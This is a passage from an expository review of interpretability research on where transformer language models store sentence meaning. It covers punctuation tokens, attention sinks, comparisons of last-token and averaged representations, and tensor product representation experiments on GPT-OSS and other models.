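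At layer 4, GPT-2 did well when Chauhan and colleagues zeroed every token's vector except the question mark's, but badly when they zeroed only the full stops. This is strange because the question mark was intact in both cases. The researchers suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, zeroed the full stops and restored a growing share of the other tokens, from one in fifteen to four in five. Accuracy gradually fell as they restored more tokens.

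The attention formula may explain this. A zeroed vector adds no prompt-specific information to the weighted sum, so when every vector except the question mark's is zero, all such information comes from the question mark. Restoring the words adds their contributions to the same sum. The full stops may normally help the model weigh these contributions, and without them it may use the words badly. Whatever the cause, the full stops were necessary only when the words were present. A token is therefore necessary or sufficient only in a particular setting, and the sufficiency test creates a setting that never arises in normal use.

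Chauhan and colleagues also swapped vectors between prompts, which avoids unnatural zero vectors. For example, they replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", and asked the model whether Ben was purple.

DeepSeek answered as though it had read the second sentence about 20% of the time at most layers, but about 60% of the time at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma hardly responded at any layer. When Chauhan and colleagues instead swapped the vectors of the whole first sentence except its full stop, the effect started high and then dropped sharply. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, this drop coincided with the peak in the full stop's effect. These two models seem to move information from the sentence to its full stop in the first few layers, after which swapping the words' vectors has less effect.

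It is hard to tell why Gemma differed, because the three models vary in so many ways. Chauhan and colleagues mention that GPT-2 has the shortest context window and that Gemma was trained partly to imitate a larger model. The models also differ in size and design, and fine-tuning updated all of GPT-2's weights but only small additions to the other two. Fine-tuning on thousands of short sentences that all end in full stops might itself have taught GPT-2 and DeepSeek to gather information there. Chauhan and colleagues also zeroed only punctuation, so we don't know whether the same number of other tokens would have been just as important.

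### Attention sinks

Chen and colleagues began their work after noticing that models attend heavily to punctuation, which they took as a sign that it holds useful information. The punctuation could also be an *attention sink*, a token that receives a great deal of attention regardless of its meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant.

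The first token is usually the sink. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a model with 15 billion parameters in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention. This fell to 4.8% when researchers added a gate that let each head output nothing, which suggests that most of the attention had only served to let heads do this. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes sinks as uninformative, and its list of sinks in decoders also includes strong delimiters and words with little meaning. But Razzhigaev and colleagues found that much the same kinds of token hold the most context.

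A token with a large attention weight can still have little effect, because the model multiplies the weight by a transformed version of the token's vector. If a full stop has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.01, it contributes a vector of length 0.009. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 1 contributes about eleven times as much. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) found that in BERT, full stops and commas received large weights but generally contributed little.

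*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that punctuation tokens lose information about the text before them. In the Llama and Qwen models studied, full stops and line breaks can attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, whatever comes before them. An early layer then makes a few numbers in their vectors enormous. Before the next attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard length, which shrinks the other numbers in these vectors almost to nothing. For example, if two full stops have the vectors (1000, 1) and (1000, −1), where the second number records the sentiment, rescaling them to a length of 1 gives roughly (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001). The results are nearly identical, so later tokens can get little information from them about whether the text was praise or criticism.

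This happens to only a small number of tokens in a text, so other full stops could still gather meaning. Layers near the end of the model also cancel the extreme values, which could make information in the other numbers readable again. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found tokens in DeepSeek-14B that behaved normally up to layer 22 and only then became sinks, although not all models had such tokens. A token could therefore gather context in early layers and serve as a sink later.

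Some sinks also pass on information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish null sinks, which contribute almost nothing, from broadcast sinks, which send the same substantial update to many positions. Both attract heavy attention, but setting a null sink's contribution to zero does little harm, while doing the same to a broadcast sink does more. They found both kinds in models that process images, so their results show what transformers can do but not what language models do with punctuation.

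Work on language models also suggests that sinks can do more than absorb attention. *Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that some sinks mark the tokens that attend to them, so that later layers can treat those tokens as a group. *Contribution Weights* (2026) concludes that the first token in Llama-8B counteracts weak contributions from other tokens, because its contribution points in the opposite direction.

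Attention sinks could explain some of the punctuation results but not others. Zeroing a full stop may remove a sink as well as any information stored there, so accuracy might drop only because attention heads have lost their usual place to put unused attention. This weakens Chauhan and colleagues' evidence that punctuation is necessary. Swapping the vectors of two full stops should avoid the problem, because a null sink would contribute almost nothing before or after the swap. Such swaps changed answers in GPT-2 and DeepSeek, and Tigges and colleagues changed Pythia's answers by replacing the commas. These results therefore point to content stored at the punctuation. Sinks also can't explain how Chen and colleagues' method retrieved a hidden fact.

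Some models therefore do gather a sentence's meaning at its punctuation, but this is not a general rule, and other tokens can serve the same purpose. Tigges and colleagues found that GPT-2 gathered sentiment at the noun "movie" in a simple film-review prompt. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, when Qwen3, Llama and Mistral models processed logic prompts, the most influential tokens were those that closed or anchored each block, such as the truth value at the end of a fact. These tokens were not all punctuation marks, and their relative influence differed between model families. Anyone who wants to read a sentence's meaning from a single token would have to test which token works for their model and task.

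## Is the last token enough, or must several tokens be combined?

Many people who need one vector for a text use the decoder's vector at the last token. This is reasonable because, with a causal mask, only the last vector can in general reflect the whole text. The main alternative is to average the vectors of all the tokens. Averaging often works better, even though it includes vectors from early tokens, which can't reflect most of the text.

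### What an average keeps and dilutes

In the worked example of one decoder layer, the vector at the full stop was (0.24, 0.24, 0.24), with equal traces of "film", "not" and "good". The average of all six vectors is (0.53, 0.31, 0.25). Every trace is stronger in the average because each word's own vector contains a strong trace of that word. Earlier words also have more weight in the average because more positions can attend to them.

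Averaging weakens information that the model computes only late in the sentence. Suppose an MLP computes the negative verdict wherever information about both "not" and "good" is present, which is at two of the six tokens, "good" and the full stop. The last token then holds the verdict at full strength, while the average holds it at a third. A probe can scale it back up unless variation from the other four tokens obscures it.

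In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived a general version of the argument for averaging. They calculated upper bounds on how strongly the last token's vector and the average of all token vectors can respond to a small change in one input token. The bound for the last token depends only on the input token's influence on the final position, which can shrink quickly with depth. The bound for the average depends on the input token's influence averaged over all positions. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't prove that the average responds more.

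Their experiments used three frozen decoders to rank documents in seven collections by their similarity to a query. Averaging the token vectors always scored higher than using the last token alone, and the overall margin was wide. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and evidence, Mistral-7B scored 42.1 out of 100 with the average and 0.4 with the last token. The last vector may still hold information about the sentence despite this low score, because a similarity search compares whole vectors and much of the last vector may serve to predict the next token.

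A trained classifier can ignore the irrelevant parts of a vector, which makes the gap much smaller. In *Towards Improved Sentence Representations Using Token Graphs*, Mantri, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on vectors from frozen models. These are their results for two decoders (higher is better).

| Task | Llama-3B, last token | Llama-3B, average | Mistral-7B, last token | Mistral-7B, average |
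|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality of a sentence | 37.4 | 20.9 | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 91.7 | 87.0 | 92.6 | 89.9 |
| Sentiment of a full review | 90.6 | 92.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 74.1 | 78.6 | 72.4 | 78.0 |

The last token was better than several tokens combined for the sentiment of one sentence, but worse for the sentiment of a whole review. A review contains many judgments, and its last token may mostly reflect the final few.

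*PoolBench* supports the same conclusion for long texts. It tested 17 concepts, such as academic tone and politeness, mostly in passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best pooling rule, which combines windows of tokens, averaged 0.780 across three decoders, and the last token averaged 0.764. Six concepts were so easy that every rule scored above 0.9. On six of medium difficulty, the best rule led by 0.04 to 0.11. The benchmark chose its layer by how well the plain average did there. This may have slightly favoured averaging, but the ranking of the rules barely changed between layers.

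Neither the last token nor a combination of tokens is always better. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance themes in text. The last token did best for the environmental theme, and taking the maximum across tokens in each dimension did best for the other two. *M3DR* (2025) found that the last token scored 49.3 and the average across tokens scored 35.9 in a document-retrieval model built on Gemma 3. Training a model for retrieval can teach it to put a summary wherever the system will read it, so this result may be weak evidence about ordinary decoders.

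### Translated sentences in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo and colleagues ran sentences from novels and their translations, each 40 to 80 tokens long, through DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters. They represented each sentence by its last token's vector, the average of its last several tokens' vectors, or those vectors joined end to end. They compared these options without training a classifier, using Information Imbalance to measure how well the English vectors predicted the Italian ones.

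All three representations worked best in the central layers, and the average worked best overall. In deep layers, averaging more tokens steadily improved prediction. The researchers also measured what share of a sentence's nearest neighbours was the same in both languages. This share peaked at about 0.1 for the last token, 0.4 for the average of 20 tokens and 0.2 for the same 20 vectors joined together.

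The average did better than the joined vectors, even though the joined vectors contain all the information in it. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that averaging helped by discarding the positions of words, which differ between languages and matter little to the meaning.

They conclude that semantic information is spread across many tokens rather than concentrated in the last one. But they had left out the final two tokens of each sentence, which were usually punctuation. Their "last token" was therefore usually a word or word piece near the end, and they never tested the full stop, which is the token most likely to summarise the sentence. The last word of a sentence also often differs in meaning from the last word of its translation, which would make the two vectors less alike even if both held the full meaning of the sentence. A fairer test would compare the vectors at the final punctuation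 mark, using only sentences that end in the same mark so that its identity could not help match sentences to their translations.

Acevedo and colleagues also measured how well the last token predicted earlier tokens in the same sentence. In the first layers, it predicted almost nothing about a token five positions back. It predicted earlier tokens best between about 60% and 90% of the way through the model, where translations also predicted each other well. This suggests that tokens repeat some of the sentence's content in those layers, though a shared topic or style could also explain the result.

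### Generated text in Qwen3-14B

In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) prompted Qwen3-14B with 1,024 image captions, each paired with an instruction to imagine the scene. They collected the final-layer vectors of the 128 tokens it generated for each caption, then tested whether captions with similar vectors belonged to images that DINOv2, an image model, also represents as similar. They measured this alignment with a form of CKA in which unrelated data score about 0.

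| Vector from the generated text | Alignment with images |
|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.411 |
| Maximum in each dimension | 0.351 |
| Average weighted by attention | 0.293 |
| Best single position | 0.291 |

The average did much better than any single position. Wang and colleagues also averaged the first, middle and final thirds of the text separately, and found that mixtures of the three vectors did better than any one alone. They found the same pattern when they compared vectors for mathematics and science problems with those for the correct solutions, and vectors for protein names with those for the proteins' structures.

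Averaging the prompt tokens, by contrast, brought no gain. Their average scored only 0.184, about the same as the best individual tokens near the end of the prompt. The prompt already contained the caption, so generating text must have made the caption's content easier to read from the vectors.

Combining generated tokens may help partly because generation adds content. For example, given a caption about the Poolbeg generating station, the model recalled that it is a power station in Dublin. Different generated tokens can hold different recalled facts, so the benefit of combining them is weaker evidence about how a model spreads a given sentence's meaning over that sentence's own tokens.

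### Why the results for input tokens differ

Acevedo and colleagues found that averaging input tokens helps, while Wang and colleagues found that it doesn't. The studies differ in at least five ways that could explain the disagreement.

- **Tokens averaged.** Acevedo and colleagues averaged up to 20 tokens from the end of a long sentence, all of which could draw on about half the sentence or more. Wang and colleagues averaged the whole prompt, including tokens that came before most of the caption.
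- **Last token.** Acevedo and colleagues removed the final punctuation. Wang and colleagues' prompts ended in a full stop, so the end of the prompt was a stronger competitor.
- **Layer.** Wang and colleagues took their main results from the final layer, although they found that prompt tokens align best with images in the middle layers.
- **Task.** A translation shares all of a sentence's meaning, but an image shares only what is visible.
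- **Measure.** Information Imbalance depends on nearest neighbours, while CKA compares all the similarities in the dataset.

Whether averaging input tokens works better than using the last one probably depends on the measure, because Wang and colleagues' own results for captions change with it. They measured the share of a caption's ten nearest neighbours that were also among the ten nearest for its image. This was 0.078 for the average of the caption's tokens and 0.062 for its last token. The average was also better at ranking matching images, but slightly worse at sorting captions into the same clusters as the images.

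The layer can't be the whole explanation, because the last token was also a poor predictor at DeepSeek-V3's final layer, where only 3% of its nearest neighbours were the same in both languages. Settling this would require varying one of these factors at a time.

The causal mask itself limits how well averages of input tokens work. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, got around this by giving the model the text twice and averaging only the second copy, where even the first word can draw on the whole text. To test this, they took sentences that began identically but ended differently, and averaged only the vectors of the shared beginning. Those vectors are identical when the text appears once, but in the second copy they reflected the different endings. When Ding and colleagues stopped the second copy from attending to the first, the score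 on a sentence-similarity test fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

### Different parts or noisy copies

Wang and colleagues conclude that generated tokens hold complementary information. Averaging the tokens should improve results if this is true, but it should also improve them if every token holds the same information with some noise.

Suppose that each of 16 tokens holds the sentiment S plus its own independent noise:

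*T*ᵢ = S + *n*ᵢ

If S has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 4, the correlation between one token and S is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Averaging the 16 tokens divides the noise variance by 16, to 0.25. This doubles the correlation to 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, even though every token holds the same property and no other useful information.

Wang and colleagues tested whether averaging alone could explain their result. They added random noise to the averaged vectors 100 times and measured the alignment again. The original averages aligned better than the noisy versions, but this advantage disappeared when they shuffled the images so that the captions no longer matched. This rules out the possibility that reducing noise raises the score even for unrelated data.

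The test does not rule out noisy copies, because redundant tokens would pass it just as complementary ones would. In the example with 16 tokens, adding noise with a variance of 4 to the average would lower its correlation with S from 0.89 to 0.44, and shuffling would remove the correlation.

Two further experiments by Wang and colleagues are more informative. In the first, they had the model respond to the same prompt three times and found that mixing the three averages worked better than using any one alone. The improvement could also come from noise cancelling out, since three responses to one prompt are close to repeated measurements. In the second, they mixed vectors from captions of three different regions of an image, and the gain was larger. The captions' content was complementary, but only because the researchers had supplied different descriptions.

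Much of the noise in a token's vector is information about something else, such as the token's own identity. This information affects comparisons of whole vectors, but a trained probe can learn to ignore it. One could train two probes for the same property, one on a single token and the other on several tokens together. If the second did no better, the gain from averaging must have come from removing irrelevant information. Mantri and colleagues' results for single sentences fit this explanation, since a trained classifier predicted sentiment better from the last token than from the average.

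A probe fitted at one token may work poorly at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction at the last token, used it to score every token, and kept the highest score. This worked less well than reading the last token alone, perhaps only because earlier tokens encode the concept differently.

### What averaging loses

Different sets of vectors can have the same average. If one text has the token vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and another has (0, 1) and (0, −1), both average to (0, 0). Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) call this collapse in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, and describe it as a risk when two texts have similar averages but their tokens are spread out differently. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the work, averaging remains informative when texts have distinct averages and each text's tokens lie close to that text's average.

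Averaging loses more information about a sentence's structure than about its meaning. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3 again, using about 2,000 sentences of at most ten words. They paired each sentence with a paraphrase, and also with a sentence that had the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Their similarity score is 1 if the nearest neighbours in the two sets of vectors match perfectly and 0 if the sets are unrelated.

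For pairs with the same structure, joining the tokens' vectors end to end gave a similarity above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging the vectors lowered that similarity, though it stayed above 0.4. For paraphrases, averaging raised the similarity, so the best way to combine tokens depends on which property one wants to read. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni call the last token an impoverished version of the combined vectors, but they base this on the earlier study without final punctuation and on informal tests of their own.

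Averaging the vectors can also hide how words combine. If each vector in the four film sentences recorded only its own word, the sentiment would still be in the exclusive-or form after averaging, and a linear probe couldn't detect it.

GLOT, a method from Mantri and colleagues, shares information between tokens before combining them. It links tokens whose vectors have a cosine similarity above a threshold, uses a small trained network to update each vector from those it is linked to, and then takes a weighted average. On grammaticality, Llama-3B scored 55.1 with GLOT and 43.3 with a method that learns weights for the tokens but does not link them.

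They also hid a short phrase containing a negation among random words and trained classifiers to interpret it. When 90% of the tokens were random, accuracy with Mistral-7B was 63.8% for the plain average, 78.4% for learned weights and over 97% for GLOT. The frozen vectors therefore contained the information needed to interpret the phrase. But GLOT's network has millions of trained parameters and could have computed the phrase's meaning from the identities of the words, so the result doesn't show that Mistral had already combined them.

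*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) broke token vectors down into 64 learned patterns and measured how much each pattern contributed to the average of those vectors. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most, as did subjects, objects and the main word of the sentence. Punctuation contributed far less. This contrasts with the decoders in which punctuation held the most recoverable context, but the model here was a small encoder trained to produce good sentence vectors, and every token in an encoder can draw on the whole sentence, not only on the words before it. A token that contributes little to the average may still hold a lot of information if its vector points in a different direction from the rest.

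### What token covariance maps measure

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, avoids reducing a text to one vector by mapping how all its positions relate to each other at a given layer. Let *H* be a table with one row for each of the *T* tokens and one column for each of the *D* dimensions. Eliasof subtracts the average token vector from every row to get *H*′, and calculates:

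*C* = *H*′*H*′ᵀ / *D*

Each entry of *C* shows whether two tokens depart from the average in similar ways. The map's *effective rank* indicates how many independent patterns these departures follow. If two patterns each account for half the variation, the effective rank is 2. If one accounts for 99% and the other for 1%, it is about 1.06.

In 14 decoders and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the effective rank fell to a minimum partway through the network and rose again in later layers. Eliasof describes this as compressing the prompt and then comparing the answers. The map shows only how tokens differ, so it can't show whether they become copies of one another in the compressed layers. If every token held an identical copy of the sentiment, subtracting the average would remove it completely.

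A low effective rank may also have a simpler cause, an attention sink whose vector is many times longer than the others. The difference between that vector and the rest would then dominate the map. Eliasof reports that vector length affects the size of the measurements more than the depth of the minimum, but this doesn't rule out sinks as part of the cause.

An intervention gives better evidence about what the positions hold. Eliasof replaced one candidate answer's vectors near the compressed layers with those of a different answer of the same length. In about one case in ten, the model then ranked the new answer above all the original ones. So at least some information about each answer was still in that answer's own tokens, and the model later used it.

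## What does a token record about the other words in its sentence?

Swapping whole vectors, as Eliasof did, can show that a model uses them, but not what they record. The vector at the end of "The spy helped the poet." might record only that the text mentions a spy and a poet, or also who helped whom. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky looked for a formula that could produce such a vector from the words and their places in the sentence. Their formula has to account for the whole vector, whereas a probe finds only one property of it.

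### Binding a word to its place

The formula is a *tensor product representation*, which Smolensky proposed in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987). It treats a sentence as a set of pairs, each made up of a *filler*, such as the word "cats", and a *role*, such as being the subject. Each filler and each role has its own vector.

Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 0) and the vector for "dogs" is (0, 1). Adding the two gives (1, 1) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so the sum shows which animals are involved but not which one does the chasing. The formula therefore *binds* each word to its role before adding, by multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. With (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object, the results are:

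| Sentence | Subject pair | Object pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
| dogs chase cats | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 1) |

The sums now differ, and they are enough to recover each word. Averaging the first two numbers and then the last two gives the subject, which is (1, 0), or "cats", in the first sentence and (0, 1), or "dogs", in the second. Halving each pair's difference instead of its sum gives the object. Both calculations are weighted sums, so a linear probe could learn them.

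The example leaves out "chase", which would add the same amount to both sentences. Giving it a third role would require role vectors with at least three numbers, because exact recovery works only if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If there are more roles than numbers in each role vector, the words interfere with one another, but Smolensky notes that the interference grows gradually.

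A real model's vectors don't contain such tidy numbers, so McCoy and colleagues train the filler vectors, the role vectors and a final linear step that converts the products into a vector of the right length. They train these parts to match the model's own vectors as closely as possible, while keeping the model frozen. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) introduced the method and applied it to recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time.

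A flexible enough formula might fit anything, so McCoy and colleagues first tested the formula on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. They replaced each network's vectors with the formula's and checked whether the output was still right. When the roles gave each letter's distance from both ends of the list, average accuracy was at least 97% for every combination of network and task. The formula failed when all letters shared one role, because it then ignored their order. Roles based on a letter's neighbours also did worse than roles based on distance from both ends, even though there were 729 of them rather than 21. A good fit therefore depends on the kind of role, not just on the number of parameters.

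These small networks also show that a token does not have to record its neighbours. In an ordinary transformer, a formula that gave each vector only its own letter and position preserved almost all of the correct outputs. McCoy and colleagues then built a transformer whose output stage could read only the first position, which forced the first vector to hold the entire list.

### Rebuilding a sentence from its full stop

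McCoy and colleagues next studied full stops in seven decoders, which ranged from GPT-2-XL to a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. The texts were of three kinds:

- lists of three to five nouns
- simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet."
- complex sentences, with features such as subordinate clauses and the passive voice

For each model, they took the full stop's vector at five layers and trained a small new transformer to write out the preceding text from that vector alone. They counted an answer as correct only if every word was right and in the right order.

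The new decoders were right on all of the simple sentences, and typically on more than 85% of the lists and more than 50% of the complex sentences. Guessing or memorising could not explain the perfect score, because there were 102,400 possible simple sentences and the test sentences were not in the training data. Badger's decoders did far worse on ordinary text, but here each sentence followed one of a few templates and used a small vocabulary, so there was much less information to recover.

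The scores for simple sentences were perfect even at the first layer, where attention had run only once. One step of attention is evidently enough to carry recoverable information about every content word to the full stop, as in the earlier worked example of a decoder layer. The experiment adds to the evidence that full stops hold context, but it doesn't show that they are special in this respect, because McCoy and colleagues did not try to rebuild sentences from other tokens.

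To find out how the full stop stores the words, they gave the decoders the formula's vectors in place of the real ones. For simple sentences, a formula with three roles (subject, verb and object) again gave perfect accuracy. For complex sentences, roles based on a word's distance from both ends of the sentence did substantially better than roles based on its grammatical position.

This might have happened because the decoders' task was to write words in order. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained new decoders to write the sentence's grammatical tree, using the same two sets of formula vectors. The distance-based vectors still did better. The full stop seems to store something closer to the sequence of words than to their grammatical structure, and the new decoders apparently derived the grammar from that sequence.

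The decoders were also more accurate on the formula's vectors than on the real ones they had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy on complex sentences rose from 71% to 96%. The formula builds its vector directly from the correct words, so the improvement can't come from extra information in the full stop. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the real vectors only approximately follow the pattern that the formula produces exactly.

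In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) found that, for simple sentences, the formula accounted for over 60% of the variation in full-stop vectors in three large language models and over 90% in three embedding models, which are trained to produce sentence vectors. Only the subject, verb and object varied between sentences, so some of the unexplained variation in the language models may reflect how the words combine, which a sum of separate pairs can't express.

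In the film sentence, a formula of this kind would record "not" and "good" separately. That is enough to reproduce the wording, but the sentiment would still have to be computed as an exclusive-or of the two. So even if a sentence can be rebuilt from its full stop, the model may not have computed at that token what the sentence implies.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether a word keeps the same code when it moves to another place in the sentence. They trained the formula without certain pairs of word and place, then tested it on sentences that contained them. If it had learned an unrelated code for every pair, so that "doctor" as a subject shared nothing with "doctor" as an object, it could do no better than chance at matching the *n* leftover words to the *n* empty places. It would then be right once in *n*! attempts, or one time in six for three words. It did far better than that at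 the middle layer of all seven models. The vectors therefore seem to combine a reusable code for the word with a reusable code for its place.

All of these results depend on a decoder the researchers trained for the purpose. They show what information can be decoded from the full stop, but the language model itself might never use that information.

### Does each token record the words before it?

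The second experiment removed this limitation by having GPT-OSS itself answer from the formula's vectors. McCoy and colleagues used six tasks, three of them about grammar. The grammar examples below leave out the adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses that the real ones included.

| Task | Example | Answer | GPT-OSS's usual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 | Above 96% |
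| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. | 76% |
| Running code | Put Q in front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V | Above 96% |
| Active to passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. | 94% |
| Past to present | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. | Above 96% |
| Statement to question | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? | Above 96% |

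They kept the original vectors for the instructions and worked examples at the start of each prompt, which were the same every time. They replaced every later vector, at every layer, with the vector given by the formula, starting at the first token that varied between prompts. GPT-OSS then had to produce its answer from these replacements.

They compared five versions of the formula, which differ in what they put into each vector. For the word "helped" in "The spy helped the poet.", the versions are:

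| Version | Contents of the vector at "helped" |
|---|---|
| Words without order | "The", "spy" and "helped", all with the same role |
| Own word, by order | "helped" as the third word |
| All words so far, by order | "The", "spy" and "helped", each with its distance from both ends of the text so far |
| Own word, by task | "helped" as the main verb |
| All words so far, by task | "The" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject noun and "helped" as the verb, each in relation to the verb |

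The last version did best on all six tasks. Its average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. Versions that gave each vector only its own word did worse, so GPT-OSS must rely on some of what its tokens record about earlier words.

Much of the best version's flexibility comes from the phrase "in relation to the verb". The word "spy" has a different role in the vector at "helped" than in the vector at "poet", so the formula can store the same word differently, or hardly at all, in each token's vector. McCoy and colleagues chose this design because an adjective like "tall" should affect the noun it describes more than a noun elsewhere in the sentence.

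The result does not show that every token records every earlier word, because a formula that covers everything in the vectors can succeed even if it also includes information they lack. McCoy and colleagues used the same list of pairs at every layer, including the starting vectors, which can't hold anything about other words. For those vectors, training could make the unneeded pairs contribute nothing. They point out that to learn exactly what each vector contains, one would have to trim the formula until its accuracy dropped.

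The versions with only a token's own word also use information about other words, because the token's role depends on them. Describing "clever" as an adjective that modifies the object requires knowledge of the words around it. In arithmetic, a number's role included the operators before it. On the coding task, the own-word version with 99 task-based roles slightly outperformed the version with all earlier words and 1,329 roles based on order. A token that records its own place in the structure may therefore need to store few of the other words.

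McCoy and colleagues defined these roles themselves, using what they knew about each task. That is feasible for arithmetic or for sentences built from a known grammar, but nobody has a ready list of roles for ordinary prose. A different set of roles might fit equally well and lead to a different account of what the tokens store.

### Changing a word and moving a word

If a vector is a sum of pairs, one can edit it by subtracting one pair and adding another. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet.", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the pair for "spy" and added the matching pair for "astronaut". According to the formula, every token from "spy" onwards contains a pair for "spy", so a complete edit changes the vectors at "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the full stop, at every layer. The edit succeeds if GPT-OSS answers as though the prompt had contained "astronaut".

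Average accuracy was 90.3% across 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. Some edits changed a word or number in place, and others moved it.

| Complete edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Change which list the function receives | 96% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
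| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective within a sentence | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

For example, researchers moved "polite" in the vectors for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" without changing the prompt. GPT-OSS then responded as though the economists, not the tourists, were polite, so the model must take the relation between an adjective and its noun partly from these vectors.

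An edit like this might change only a word's position in the sequence. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that both moved "popular" from fifth word to eighth. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", it moves from a phrase that modifies the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", it moves from the object to a phrase that modifies the object. If only position mattered, either edit should work in either sentence.

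Across eight such comparisons, edits worked 94–100% of the time in the sentences they were designed for, but only 0–61% in the others. GPT-OSS's tokens therefore record grammatical structure as well as order, at least in these tasks. For full stops, order fitted better than grammatical structure. McCoy and colleagues suggest that ordinary tokens may hold the grammatical information that full stops mostly lack.

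They then repeated the edits on the target token's vector alone. Changing a word's identity worked almost as well as before, but moving a word to a different structural place worked much less well.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS keeps a word's identity fairly close to the word and spreads the sentence's structure over more tokens. The conclusion about word identity fits what Brunner and colleagues found in BERT, where a trained map could usually identify a token from its own vector even at the last layer. Later tokens may well hold traces of "spy", but those traces have little influence if GPT-OSS retrieves the word from the word's original position when it writes the answer.

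The second half makes sense because a word's place in the sentence structure is a relation to other words. If "polite" modifies "economists", the vector at "economists" may record that it has an adjective, and the vector at "tourists" may record that it has none. Editing only the vector at "polite" leaves the other two unchanged, so the model receives conflicting evidence about who was polite.

If editing one token doesn't have the intended effect, the tokens may hold redundant copies of the information, and the unedited copies could outweigh the edited one. The tokens may instead hold complementary parts of it, so that changing one part leaves the whole inconsistent. Researchers could try to tell these cases apart by editing the other tokens singly and in combination.

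The causal mask could also explain some of the contrast, because it lets information travel only forward through the prompt. If GPT-OSS recomputed the other vectors after a local edit, attention would carry "astronaut" forward to "helped", "poet" and the full stop, making the local edit close to a complete one. But attention could not carry a change at "polite" back to "economists", which comes earlier. A local edit could succeed in changing a word and fail in moving one for this reason alone. Holding the other vectors at their original values would rule this out.

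These tests took more than 3,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips and included only one large language model, GPT-OSS. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* offers some evidence that the pairing of fillers and roles is not peculiar to GPT-OSS. It studied a very different model, trained on the board game Othello, and its probes separated the model's record of the board into vectors for squares, vectors for colours and a rule for binding them. This result is not evidence about whether other language models keep identity local and spread structure out.

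The choice of tasks probably matters more. To rewrite a sentence in the passive, a model must copy most of the words, and the obvious place to find a word is its own position. Judging whether a review is favourable requires no copying. Changing "good" to "bad" at that one token might then have much less effect, because the model may already have stored the sentiment at a comma and read it from there, as Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia.

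## How can one token carry word, sentence and document information at once?

Suppose "The film was not good." comes from a long review. "Film" is a noun, its sentence asserts something, and the document is about cinema. The part of speech usually changes at the next word, the speech act (here, an assertion) lasts until the end of the utterance, and the topic may last for the whole document. A property's *scale* is the length of text over which it stays the same.

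If a model records the topic at every token, some components of the vectors should stay much the same throughout the document, while those that record part of speech should keep changing. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) used this idea in *Language Through a Prism* to separate word, sentence and document information in BERT.

### Splitting a dimension into slow and fast parts

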